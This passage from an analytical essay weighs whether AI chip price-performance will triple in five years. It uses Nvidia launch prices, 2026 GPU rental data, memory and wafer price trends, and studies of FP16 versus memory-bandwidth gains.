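| Estimate | Doubling time | Five-year multiple |
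|---|---|---|
| GPUs in FP32 at shop prices, 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | 2.0 |
| GPUs on Passmark's speed test, to 2017 | 3.7 years | 2.6 |
| Cotra's figure for 2008–2018 | 3–4 years | 2.4–3.2 |
| GPUs in FP16 at shop prices, 2015–2020 | 3.0 years | 3.2 |
| Leading data-centre hardware with its server | 2.6 years | 3.7 |
| GPUs of all classes (Baily and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 3.9 |
| Cotra's forecast for around 2025 | 2.5 years | 4.0 |
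| CPUs since 1940 | 2.3 years | 4.5 |
| Nordhaus | 1.6 years | 8.7 |
| GPUs in fused FP16 at shop prices, 2015–2020 | 1.5 years | 10 |

The middle of this list is a little under fourfold. Threefold is within the main cluster but towards its lower end.

### What five years bought

Planners want to know how often five years have brought less than a threefold gain, and fitted trends obscure this. A simple test is to compare Nvidia's leading data-centre chips: the P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020), H100 (2022), B200 (2024) and B300 (2025). All speeds below are peak FP16 figures, so a change of number format can't produce the gain.

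Prices are the least reliable input to the calculation below, since most of these chips have no list price. *How Much Progress* had to leave about a third of its 102 GPUs out of its price comparisons. Each chip here has a price range, adjusted to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices, which rose about 34% from 2016 to 2025, 31% from 2017, 24% from 2020 and 6% from 2023. The midpoint of each range is the geometric mean, which Epoch AI also uses when it has only a range.

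- **P100:** Epoch AI puts the GB300 at 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation, which implies about $7,800. The price trend in *How Much Progress*, starting from $1,300 in 2007, implies about $11,000.
- **V100:** The same trend gives about $10,000 in 2017, with no reliable launch price to check it against. The range allows for an error of a factor of 1.25 either way.
- **A100:** Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $12,000. Nvidia's $199,000 server implies about $18,000 per GPU, if the rest of the machine added 38% as it did for the H100. The range treats both as 2020 prices.
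- **H100:** Epoch AI's range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023.
- **B200:** IntuitionLabs, a commercial price guide, estimates $30,000 to $50,000. The highest speed per dollar in *How Much Progress* implies about $45,000.
- **B300:** Epoch AI's range for the closely related GB300 starts at $38,000, and the highest launch price in *How Much Progress* is $55,000.

| Chip | FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price range (2025 dollars) | Midpoint | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
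|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 19 | $7,800–11,000 | $9,300 | 2.0 |
| V100 | 125 | $10,500–16,400 | $13,100 | 9.5 |
| A100 | 312 | $14,900–22,400 | $18,300 | 17.0 |
| H100 | 990 | $28,500–37,000 | $32,500 | 30.5 |
| B200 | 2,250 | $30,000–50,000 | $38,700 | 58.1 |
| B300 | 2,250 | $38,000–55,000 | $45,700 | 49.2 |

The gain in price-performance over a period is the rise in speed divided by the rise in real price. From the V100 to the H100, speed rose 990 / 125 = 7.9-fold and the price rose 32,500 / 13,100 = 2.5-fold, so a dollar bought 3.2 times as much speed after five years. The gain is 2.2-fold with the highest H100 price and the lowest V100 price, and 4.6-fold with the opposite extremes. With the H100 at the midpoint of its price range, the gain falls below threefold if the V100 cost less than about $9,400 when it was new.

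From the A100 to the B300, speed rose 2,250 / 312 = 7.2-fold and the price rose 45,700 / 18,300 = 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar rose 2.9-fold. This result depends on which price for the newer chip is right. At about $43,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the GB300, the gain is 3.1-fold, and at $55,000 it is 2.4-fold.

Five pairs of launches are four to six years apart. The table converts a gain G over n years to a five-year gain of G^(5/n).

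| Window | Years | Rise in speed | Rise in real price | Gain per dollar | Scaled to five years | Range, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100 | 4 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 8.8–22.6 |
| P100 to H100 | 6 | 52.1 | 3.5 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| V100 to H100 | 5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2–4.6 |
| A100 to B200 | 4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.6–8.2 |
| A100 to B300 | 5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.0–4.3 |

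At midpoint prices, only one of the five windows falls below threefold, and by very little, which makes threefold look safer than it is. The two windows that start with the P100 are far above threefold at any plausible price, but both include the arrival of tensor cores. In each of the other three, the price range is wide enough that the gain could be above or below threefold. The evidence from chips that already had tensor cores therefore fits a central estimate of threefold to fourfold much better than a floor of threefold.

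### Why the windows scatter

Nvidia's price-performance stays roughly flat between launches and then jumps. At the midpoint prices, FP16 speed per dollar rose 4.8-fold from the P100 to the V100 in one year, then 1.8-fold to the A100 over three years. It rose another 1.8-fold to the H100 and 1.9-fold to the B200, each in two years. From the B200 to the B300 it fell by about 15%, because Nvidia improved FP4 performance instead and the B300 has the same FP16 speed at a higher price. The fall is uncertain because the two chips' price ranges overlap.

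Even within one generation, the measured gain depends on which chip an analyst picks to represent 2024. SemiAnalysis calculated that the B100, the lower-powered Blackwell chip, has 77% more FP16 speed than the H100, while the top Blackwell version has 153% more. The B100's lower price would make up some of that difference in a price-performance comparison.

Launch prices also jump between generations. From the A100 to the H100, the midpoint price rose about 78% and speed rose 3.2-fold. From the H100 to the B200, the price rose about 19% and speed rose 2.3-fold. The price increases weren't proportional to the speed increases, yet speed per dollar grew by almost the same factor both times.

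Shifting the start date by a few months can therefore change a five-year result substantially. Nvidia's leading chip was the V100 in September 2017 and the A100 in September 2022, a gain of 1.8-fold. The H100 came out the next month, which raised the five-year gain to 3.2-fold.

Taking the leading chip at the end of each year gives five windows of exactly five years. The gain was 8.3-fold from 2016 to 2021, 3.2-fold from both 2017 to 2022 and 2018 to 2023, 6.1-fold from 2019 to 2024, and 2.9-fold from 2020 to 2025. Again, one window in five falls short of threefold. The geometric mean of the last four is about 3.7, the same as Epoch AI's 30% a year compounded over five years. The match is partly luck, because the prices are rough and the windows overlap so much. But it shows that a believable average of 3.7 is compatible with individual results as far apart as 2.9 and 6.1.

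Price-performance for gaming cards also stalled at times. In Bergal's data, the lowest launch price for a unit of FP32 speed did not fall from 2017 to early 2020, and it had stalled similarly between early 2009 and 2011. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a better-value GPU than its 2017 record-holder, and nobody claimed the money. Shop prices rose for a time in 2017, probably because cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards.

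### Which forecasts held up

In 2017, Grace rightly doubted the rule that price-performance rises tenfold every four years. The rule implies an 18-fold gain in five years, and no window since the V100 comes near that, even with the most favourable prices.

Bergal's fused FP16 trend also failed. It measured the arithmetic that tensor cores do and implied a tenfold gain between 2020 and 2025. The gain from the A100 to the B300 was 2.9-fold, or at most 4.3-fold within the price ranges. The trend covered the years when tensor cores first appeared, and their introduction was a one-time gain. The same study's plain FP16 trend, tenfold in ten years, did much better. It implies a 3.2-fold gain in five years, close to the gains in both windows that last exactly five years and start from a chip with tensor cores.

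The FP32 trends look too slow. A tenfold gain in 17 years implies a twofold gain in five, compared with 3.9-fold in *How Much Progress*. Some of that difference comes from tensor cores, which Nvidia extended to a 32-bit mode in 2020, and some from comparing gaming cards with data-centre chips.

Cotra's forecast of a 2.5-year doubling time was a reasonable central estimate. It is close to the 2.6 years that Rahman's figure implies for data-centre hardware, and Epoch AI's 2022 study found almost the same rate for GPUs in general. The average purchase improved faster than she forecast between 2023 and 2025, with a doubling time of 1.7 years. FP16 price-performance on Nvidia's leading chips improved somewhat more slowly, as the V100 and A100 windows imply doublings every 3.0 and 3.3 years. If Epoch AI's 2022 study is right, her figure for 2008 to 2018 was less accurate, because she thought progress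 had been slow in that decade when price-performance was already improving at about the rate she forecast for 2025.

### The leading chip, the average dollar and the best value

The windows describe a buyer who always chooses Nvidia's leading chip. A laboratory that wants the most computing power in one building may well do so, but other buyers see different gains, and the three usual ways of measuring those gains can give different results for years.

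From the H100 to the B300, FP16 speed per dollar rose only 1.6-fold over about three years. In Epoch AI's sales data, the performance bought by the average dollar rose 2.5-fold over almost the same period, partly because that series uses TPP and so counts the FP4 improvements.

The best performance per dollar on sale hardly changed in the latter part of that period. Google's TPU v6e entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 with 5.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. It was still the best chip in the table at the end of 2025, at 5.9 times, and that small rise came only from the inflation adjustment. Over the same five quarters, the performance bought by the average dollar rose 2.2-fold as Nvidia's customers moved to Blackwell, so the TPU's advantage over the average purchase shrank from 5.5-fold to 2.5-fold.

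A forecaster therefore has to decide whose gain to predict. Buyers who start with poor-value hardware can improve quickly by switching to something that already exists, even if the best hardware doesn't improve, but buyers who already own the best-value chip have to wait for a better one. A threefold gain is close to the older trend for best-value graphics cards, so it is a more natural central estimate for buyers who already choose good-value hardware than for those catching up.

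### Whether competition makes the old windows obsolete

Those who expect more than threefold reply that Nvidia had little competition during the earlier windows. In 2017 the V100 was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's best data-centre chip. By 2025, according to *How Much Progress*, AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than the B300, and Google and Broadcom have since begun to sell TPUs directly to outside customers. They argue that credible rivals would force Nvidia to pass on more of each generation's gain to buyers than it did with the H100.

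Competition could easily change the result by more than the gap between 2.9 and 3. If rivals had forced Nvidia to sell the B300 for a quarter less, the gain over the A100 would have been 3.9-fold.

So far the price data show little sign of this. In the year that AMD overtook Nvidia in FP16 speed, Nvidia probably charged more for the B300 than for the B200, although the B300 was no faster on that measure. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, although its successor was already on sale. *How Much Progress* concludes that AMD's gains are not enough to threaten Nvidia's position, mainly because developers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's equivalent. Customers who would have to rewrite code to use a rival chip have less reason to buy it, even if its peak speed is the same.

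Discarding the old windows also gives only limited support for a higher number, because the oldest ones, which start with the P100, have by far the largest gains. Without them, the remaining results are 2.9, 3.2 and 4.6. A forecaster who expects competition to push the next result well above that range is assuming price cuts that Nvidia has not yet had to make.

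## The case that threefold is too much to count on

People who think threefold is too much to count on look at what buyers pay. They argue that the cost of a transistor, which used to fall with every generation of chips, stopped falling more than a decade ago. They also point out that rental prices for both old and new AI chips rose in 2026.

### What a transistor costs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, charges its customers by the wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of a chip. The cost of a transistor follows from the wafer price:

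cost per transistor = wafer price / (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

Yield is the share of chips that work. A larger chip holds more transistors, but fewer such chips fit on a wafer, so chip area nearly cancels out:

cost per transistor ≈ wafer price / (wafer area × yield × transistors per unit of area)

JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, included the same relation, without the yield term, in its technology roadmap for fiscal 2004.

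Chip area still matters because larger chips have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with no defect is about e^(−ad), where a is the chip's area and d is the number of defects per unit area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 67% of 4 cm² chips are free of defects, but only 45% of 8 cm² chips (about the size of an H100) are. Each working transistor on the larger chip then costs about 50% more, unless the maker can switch off the faulty parts and sell the rest.

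Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, a new node used to shrink every dimension by about 30%. A transistor then took up 0.49 of its former area (0.7 × 0.7), so a wafer held 2.04 times as many. Suppose a wafer at the old node costs $5,000 and yields a trillion working transistors, or half a cent per million. The $5,000 is arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. The table shows the result for different wafer prices at the new node, assuming that yield stays the same and a new node arrives every two years.

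| New wafer price | Rise in wafer price | Cost per million transistors | Yearly fall in cost | Transistors per dollar after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0% | 0.25 cents | 30% | 6.0 times |
| $6,500 | 30% | 0.32 cents | 20% | 3.1 times |
| $7,140 | 43% | 0.35 cents | 16% | 2.4 times |
| $10,200 | 104% | 0.50 cents | 0% | 1.0 times |

The top two rows match the historical record. TechInsights and Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, both put the past decline in cost per transistor at 20% to 30% a year, though Flamm adds "while it lasted". At 20% a year, cheaper transistors alone would triple what a dollar buys in five years, whereas in the bottom row they contribute nothing.

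### Whether the cost stopped falling at 28 nm

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. Milind Shah of Google supported him at a chip engineering conference in 2023. Shah's slide showed that the cost traditionally fell to 0.7 times its previous level with each generation, but had stayed flat since 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same data as a rise in the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors) since 2012, when TSMC began mass production at 28 nm. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* puts the cost at 5 nm and 3 nm slightly above the cost at 28 nm, but questions how that can be right.

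Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company offers an alternative to shrinking. Google has less reason to exaggerate, but it buys its chips from outside manufacturers, so its figures may reflect the prices they charge rather than their production costs. If TSMC's cost per transistor kept falling while its margin grew, the price its customers pay per transistor could stay flat.

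Most of the evidence against the claim that cost per transistor stopped falling after 28 nm shows that the claim matters less than it seems to. Smaller transistors have other benefits, as Flamm stresses, and a chip that does more work with each transistor can improve even at a constant cost per transistor. Nvidia's leading chips have all used nodes newer than 28 nm since 2016, yet their FP16 speed per dollar rose about sixfold in the seven years from the V100 to the B200. That comparison excludes the gain from introducing tensor cores, which the V100 already had.

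Silicon is also a small part of the price of an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, of which about $3,400 is for everything except the memory. The chip sells for about $32,000 at Nvidia's 80% margin, so the silicon can't account for much more than a tenth of the price.

A threefold gain is therefore still possible with a flat cost per transistor, but it has to come from better designs, lower-precision arithmetic or smaller profit margins. A cautious planner may be less willing to rely on those than on the steady shrinking of transistors in earlier decades.

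### The dispute over quality-adjusted prices

Economists have disagreed about a related question, how fast chip prices fall after adjusting for quality. The official US measure, the Producer Price Index, showed microprocessor prices falling by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated a fall of 42% a year over the same period. If each rate continued for five years, a dollar would buy 1.4 times as much at the official rate and 15 times as much at the paper's rate.

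The official index uses a matched-model method, which tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This works if the maker cuts the price of an old chip when a better one appears. But suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, releases one twice as fast at $300 a year later and leaves the old list price alone. Buyers can now get the same performance for half the money, but neither chip's price has changed, so the index records no decline. Byrne and his co-authors found that Intel's list prices became much stickier over the 2000s, and they could reproduce the official trend using only those prices.

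Their own index uses a hedonic regression, which estimates the price of performance directly. In simplified form:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + δ(year)

The term δ(year) measures how much less buyers pay each year for a chip of given performance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official index, later rebuilt the model using Intel processors and prices to understand where the 42% came from.

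In slides from 2017, Flamm also complained about chip price data, describing private data as getting worse and US public data as non-existent. But the decline of 20% to 30% a year that he reports is in manufacturing cost per transistor, not the price of performance, which can fall faster if designers get more speed from each transistor or if the seller accepts a lower margin.

The official 6% is weak evidence of slow progress, because the method misses improvements in new products. The 42% doesn't settle the question for AI either, because it describes Intel's desktop processors and ends in 2013. Rental prices avoid part of the problem, because they are what customers pay now to use a chip, including an old one whose list price never changed.

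### Rents up to November 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Each figure is the midpoint of a range that the firm compiles monthly by surveying more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to 2023.

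| Period | One-year H100 rent per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Up to October 2025, the rent for this one chip fell by about 20% a year, almost exactly the pace that triples price-performance in five years. Over the next six months, the rent regained more than half of that fall in dollar terms. From early 2023 to April 2026 as a whole, it fell by about 8% a year, which would give only a 1.5-fold gain over five years.

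SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and image and video generation, and to a shortage of memory chips. When memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped purchases, which kept new capacity off the market just as demand was growing. On-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, had sold out by February.

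Rents continued to rise after April. The later figures come from several firms that measure different things, so their levels are not directly comparable:

- **August:** Data from the research firm Silicon Data show the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, as relayed by World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.
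- **1 October:** Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.
- **Mid-October:** One index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).
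- **28 November:** The B200 reached $9.52 and the B300 $10.85 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These are "implied" prices, and EconoTimes is a weaker source than SemiAnalysis.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from Ornn, found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, B200 rents 120% and H200 rents 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The sources all report rising rents, but their figures for any given chip differ. S&P Global Energy, which has started daily assessments of GPU rents, says comparable capacity is hard to price because providers, types of service and contracts vary.

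### What a renter gets for the money

Dividing a chip's hourly rent by its speed gives the price of a fixed amount of computing, which in the table is one hour at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s of peak FP16 speed. An H100 supplies 0.99 of these units per hour and a B200 supplies 2.25.

| Rents from | Date | H100 rent | B200 rent | H100 cost per unit | B200 cost per unit | Advantage of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
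| SemiAnalysis composite | March–April 2026 | $2.80 | $3.68 | $2.83 | $1.64 | 1.7 times |
| Silicon Data | August 2026 | $3.00 | $5.50–5.80 | $3.03 | $2.44–2.58 | 1.2 times |
| Nebius list prices | October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 | $4.55 | $3.78 | 1.2 times |

At the midpoint of its purchase price range, the B200 offered 1.9 times as much FP16 speed per dollar as the H100. Renters gained less in all three comparisons because owners charged more for the newer chips. By late November, the B200's rental advantage may have disappeared. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 is the better value only if an H100 costs more than $4.19 an hour, well above both October market readings. However, FP16 speed understates the B200's value because it leaves out the chip's FP4 mode and larger memory, which some renters will pay extra for.

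Estimating a renter's gain over five years requires a 2021 rent for the A100, that year's leading chip, which can be roughly inferred from hardware prices. In early 2023, an H100 rented for $3.05 an hour, and its share of a complete server cost about $41,400. Nvidia's A100 server listed at about $24,900 per GPU. If cloud companies charged the same fraction of the hardware price in 2021, the A100's contract rent was about $1.83 an hour, or $5.87 per unit of computing. This estimate is at least consistent with a later US price. In 2024, eight A100s cost about $10 an hour, or $1.25 each, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*.

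At its October 2025 contract rent, an H100 cost $1.72 per unit, so a renter who had started with an A100 in 2021 was getting 3.4 times as much per dollar. By April 2026, rent for the same chip had risen to $2.42 per unit, which cut the gain to 2.4-fold, below the threefold baseline.

A leading chip of 2026 gives a similar result. Nebius lists the B300 at $9.50 an hour, but the October transaction index for the H100 was 39% below Nebius's list price for that chip. At the same discount, a B300 would cost about $5.80 an hour, or $2.57 per unit, a 2.3-fold gain over the A100. Adjusting for five years of inflation would raise the gain to about 2.8-fold. The estimate is too rough to rule out a threefold gain, which the unadjusted figure would reach if A100 contracts had cost $2.40 an hour in 2021. But a buyer who had counted on a threefold fall in rents would have had no margin for error.

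### Memory and wafer prices

The memory shortage affects the price of new chips as well as rents. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and manufacturers make HBM and conventional DRAM on the same production lines. Conventional DRAM ran short as they moved capacity to HBM (S&P Global, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). By early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for the main type of server DRAM were heading towards five times their level a year earlier. The increases then slowed but did not stop. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast another 13% to 18% for the third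 quarter, and the firm expected 10% to 15% more in the fourth.

HBM prices lagged behind because suppliers negotiate them once a year. Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). The contracts for 2027 will be much more expensive. Samsung has reportedly asked for $4 to $5 per gigabit for its newest HBM, compared with about $1.50 for the previous type, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. These are asking prices. TrendForce expects an average rise of 121%, partly because customers are moving to the more expensive type, while the bank UBS expects about 79%.

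Nvidia decides how much of this to pass on to buyers. Memory accounts for about $3,000 of a B200's $6,400 production cost. If that memory became 121% more expensive, the chip would cost about $3,600 more to make. If Nvidia added only that amount to the price, a $32,000 chip would sell for 11% more. If it kept its margin at 80%, the price would rise by 57%, to about $50,000. Nvidia reportedly plans to charge over 15% more for its Blackwell and Rubin servers from early 2027, which is much closer to the first case.

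Cloud companies also buy large amounts of memory outside the GPU. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by 50%. If that is right, memory will take up the whole increase, and spending on everything else will fall by about 9%. That seems extreme, but even a smaller shift toward memory would leave cloud companies little extra money for processors.

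Chip designers can respond to tight DRAM supply by using less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its Rubin Ultra chip. Peak FLOP/s per dollar would not reflect that reduction in memory.

Wafer prices are rising too, though estimates of the increase differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives 5% to 10% for TSMC's advanced nodes in 2027 and up to 20% for the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？* puts the overall increase at 3% to 6% and reports that TSMC declined to comment on prices. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had started to receive notices of increases for early 2027 that could reach 20%.

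On an existing node, a 10% rise in the wafer price makes each transistor 10% more expensive, because density stays the same. But a 20% increase in the cost of everything in a B200 except its memory would add only about $680, or 2% of its price. Memory prices are a much larger threat to a threefold gain than wafer prices.

### Scarcity and the cost of production

Those who expect threefold or more reply that a shortage raises prices without making chips harder to produce. Micron's accounts support them. In the quarter to 3 September 2026, the US memory maker earned an adjusted gross margin of 87%, as its selling prices rose sharply while its production costs stayed relatively stable, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. At that margin, memory sold for almost eight times what it cost to make. Micron's operating margin was 80.7%, up from 32.3% a year earlier, according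 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix*. If competition brought the gross margin down to 60% with costs unchanged, Micron's prices would fall by about two thirds.

Margins like these encourage manufacturers to expand, and Micron is spending more on new factory space, though most of it will not be ready until late 2028 or later. Rents have also fallen after a previous shortage. GPUs were scarce in 2023 and early 2024, and the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025.

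A rising rent on an old chip is also weak evidence of what new chips offer. An H100 does the same work per hour as it did in 2023. Its rent rose because customers wanted more computing than the market could supply, and when every GPU is in use, customers will rent slower ones too. SemiAnalysis adds that H100s can be the best value for some training work. New chips could therefore improve quickly while rents rise on every model. The purchase data for 2023 to 2025 fit this account, since performance per dollar was growing fastest in 2025, just before rents began to rise.

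This is a good reason not to extrapolate from 2026. One year of high rents is weak evidence that the technology will improve less than threefold.

### Buying on a fixed date

A forecast often has to answer a narrower question, such as what a laboratory's budget will buy in 2031. The laboratory can't wait for prices to return to normal, and it will pay whatever the market charges that year. Its gain is the improvement in the technology divided by any rise in prices due to scarcity:

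gain for the buyer = technical gain / (scarcity markup at the end / scarcity markup at the start)

If chips improve by 30% a year, the technical gain over five years is 3.7-fold, and a 24% price rise from scarcity would bring the buyer's gain below threefold. H100 contract rents rose by more than that in five months. At 40% a year, the technical gain is 5.4-fold and prices would have to rise by about 80%, which is less than the increase in B200 rents that Ornn recorded in 2026. The GPU market has had two shortages in four years, so a planner can't rule out buying during another.

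Some buyers can protect themselves from rent increases. AI laboratories sign rental contracts for four or five years, and anyone who bought chips in 2025 doesn't pay 2026 rents on them. But a long contract also fixes the chip, so the renter misses the forecast gain in price-performance. Buyers who need new capacity still pay the price at the time they need it.

The same formula makes a threefold gain more likely for a forecast that starts during a shortage. If B200 rents fell from their late 2026 level back to their January level, renters would get about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar without any new technology, and better chips would have to supply only another 1.4-fold gain by 2031. Threefold is hardest to count on for someone who starts from the low rents of October 2025 and has to buy in the autumn of 2030, whatever the market is like then.

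## How the measure of performance changes the answer

The arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips has grown much faster than the speed at which they fetch data. Analysts can therefore find a five-year price-performance gain of either 1.3-fold or more than fivefold for the same chips at the same prices, depending on what they count as performance.

### The MIT FutureTech study

The clearest example is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech. They fitted trends to speed, memory size and memory bandwidth, both for Nvidia's whole range of data-centre GPUs and for only the best chip of each year. The per-dollar trends for the whole range cover the 68 GPUs for which they found a launch price.

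The researchers did not adjust prices for inflation. The last column of the table shows their results in constant dollars, assuming inflation of 2.5% a year, roughly the average for US consumer prices over the period.

| Measure, per dollar | Annual growth | Five-year multiple | Multiple in constant dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 40.8% | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| FP32 speed | 31.3% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
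| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Memory size, best chip of each year | 5.8% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, best chip of each year | 5.6% | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At these rates, price-performance over five years improves more than threefold for a buyer who needs arithmetic, and about half as much for one who needs memory. Nominal prices understate every gain because part of the rise in launch prices is inflation. Correcting for inflation multiplies each five-year figure by 1.13, which still leaves the memory figures far below three. The nominal figures are still the right ones for a laboratory with a fixed cash budget.

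Memory per dollar grew slowly because better memory made the chips more expensive. Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016 with the P100, which could read 732 billion bytes a second. That was more than twice as much as the best chip of the previous generation, which used GDDR, the cheaper memory of graphics cards. Bandwidth has since grown 26.8% a year on HBM chips, about 14 percentage points faster than on GDDR chips. But HBM chips also cost more, so most of their advantage disappears when bandwidth is measured per dollar.

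The best chip of each year has the most HBM, and its price has risen fastest. Its bandwidth grew 29.6% a year and its price 22.7%, so bandwidth per dollar grew 5.6% a year (1.296 / 1.227 = 1.056). Across all the GPUs, bandwidth grew more slowly, at 22.6% a year, but so did prices, at 14.8%.

The memory trends fit the data less well than the speed trends. For the best chips, time explains 93% of the variation in FP16 speed per dollar but only 49% of the variation in bandwidth per dollar. A slow trend always explains less of the variation, so the lower figure doesn't mean the bandwidth trend is wrong. The published statistics imply that bandwidth per dollar grows by roughly 3% to 8% a year (90% range), and even 8% would give only a 1.5-fold gain in five years.

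FP16 speed per watt on the best chips rose 55.4% a year, or about ninefold over five years. Threefold would therefore be a very conservative baseline for a data-centre owner with plenty of money but a limited power supply.

Epoch AI described the gap between arithmetic and memory earlier, in a 2023 survey of 47 AI accelerators and 1,948 other GPUs. Peak FP32 speed on the accelerators doubled every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth each took about four years to double. Epoch calculated price-performance only for FP32 arithmetic. On the accelerators, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, a 5.2-fold gain in five years. Memory bandwidth has since grown faster on Nvidia's leading chips, doubling every 2.7 years in the MIT data, but that study covers only Nvidia.

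### Gains that happen once

FP16 speed is the most natural row of the table for AI, but it also contains the most gains that Nvidia can't repeat.

The largest gain came from tensor cores. In each clock cycle, an ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle. Each of the 16 results needs four of these multiply-and-add steps, so a tensor core did 64 at once. One instruction covers all 64 steps, and each number in the two multiplied matrices is used in four of them after being fetched once, so the chip also handles fewer instructions and moves less data. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices.

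Lower-precision formats added more. Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that the H100's tensor cores run FP16 about 15 times as fast as the chip's ordinary cores run FP32, and 8-bit integers about 30 times as fast. At the survey's doubling time for FP32 speed, a 15-fold speedup equals about nine years of progress. After FP4, precision can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit, and accuracy would probably suffer too much well before that.

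Sparsity is a shortcut that Nvidia added with the A100 in 2020. Tensor cores can skip part of the work if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, which doubles the theoretical peak speed. To use it, a developer has to set half of a model's weights to zero without spoiling its answers, which isn't always possible. In *How Much Progress*, counting sparsity raises the growth of FP16 speed per dollar from 40.8% to 49.7% a year, or from 5.5-fold to 7.5-fold in five years. The doubling happened once, so anyone who extends the higher rate is assuming another gain like it.

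Nvidia also freed up space by cutting the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientists use for simulations and AI developers hardly need. The H100 can do 67 trillion FP64 operations a second and the B300 fewer than 2 trillion, so Nvidia has little left to cut. Price-performance has fallen sharply for physicists who need that precision.

Nvidia's own headline comparison shows how much these steps can add. At the COMPUTEX trade show in 2024, Jensen Huang claimed a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion FP16 operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations with sparsity on Blackwell. The claim breaks down as follows:

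| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Counting sparsity | 2 |
| Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 | 4 |
| Moving from the P100 to the V100, mostly because of tensor cores | 6.6 |
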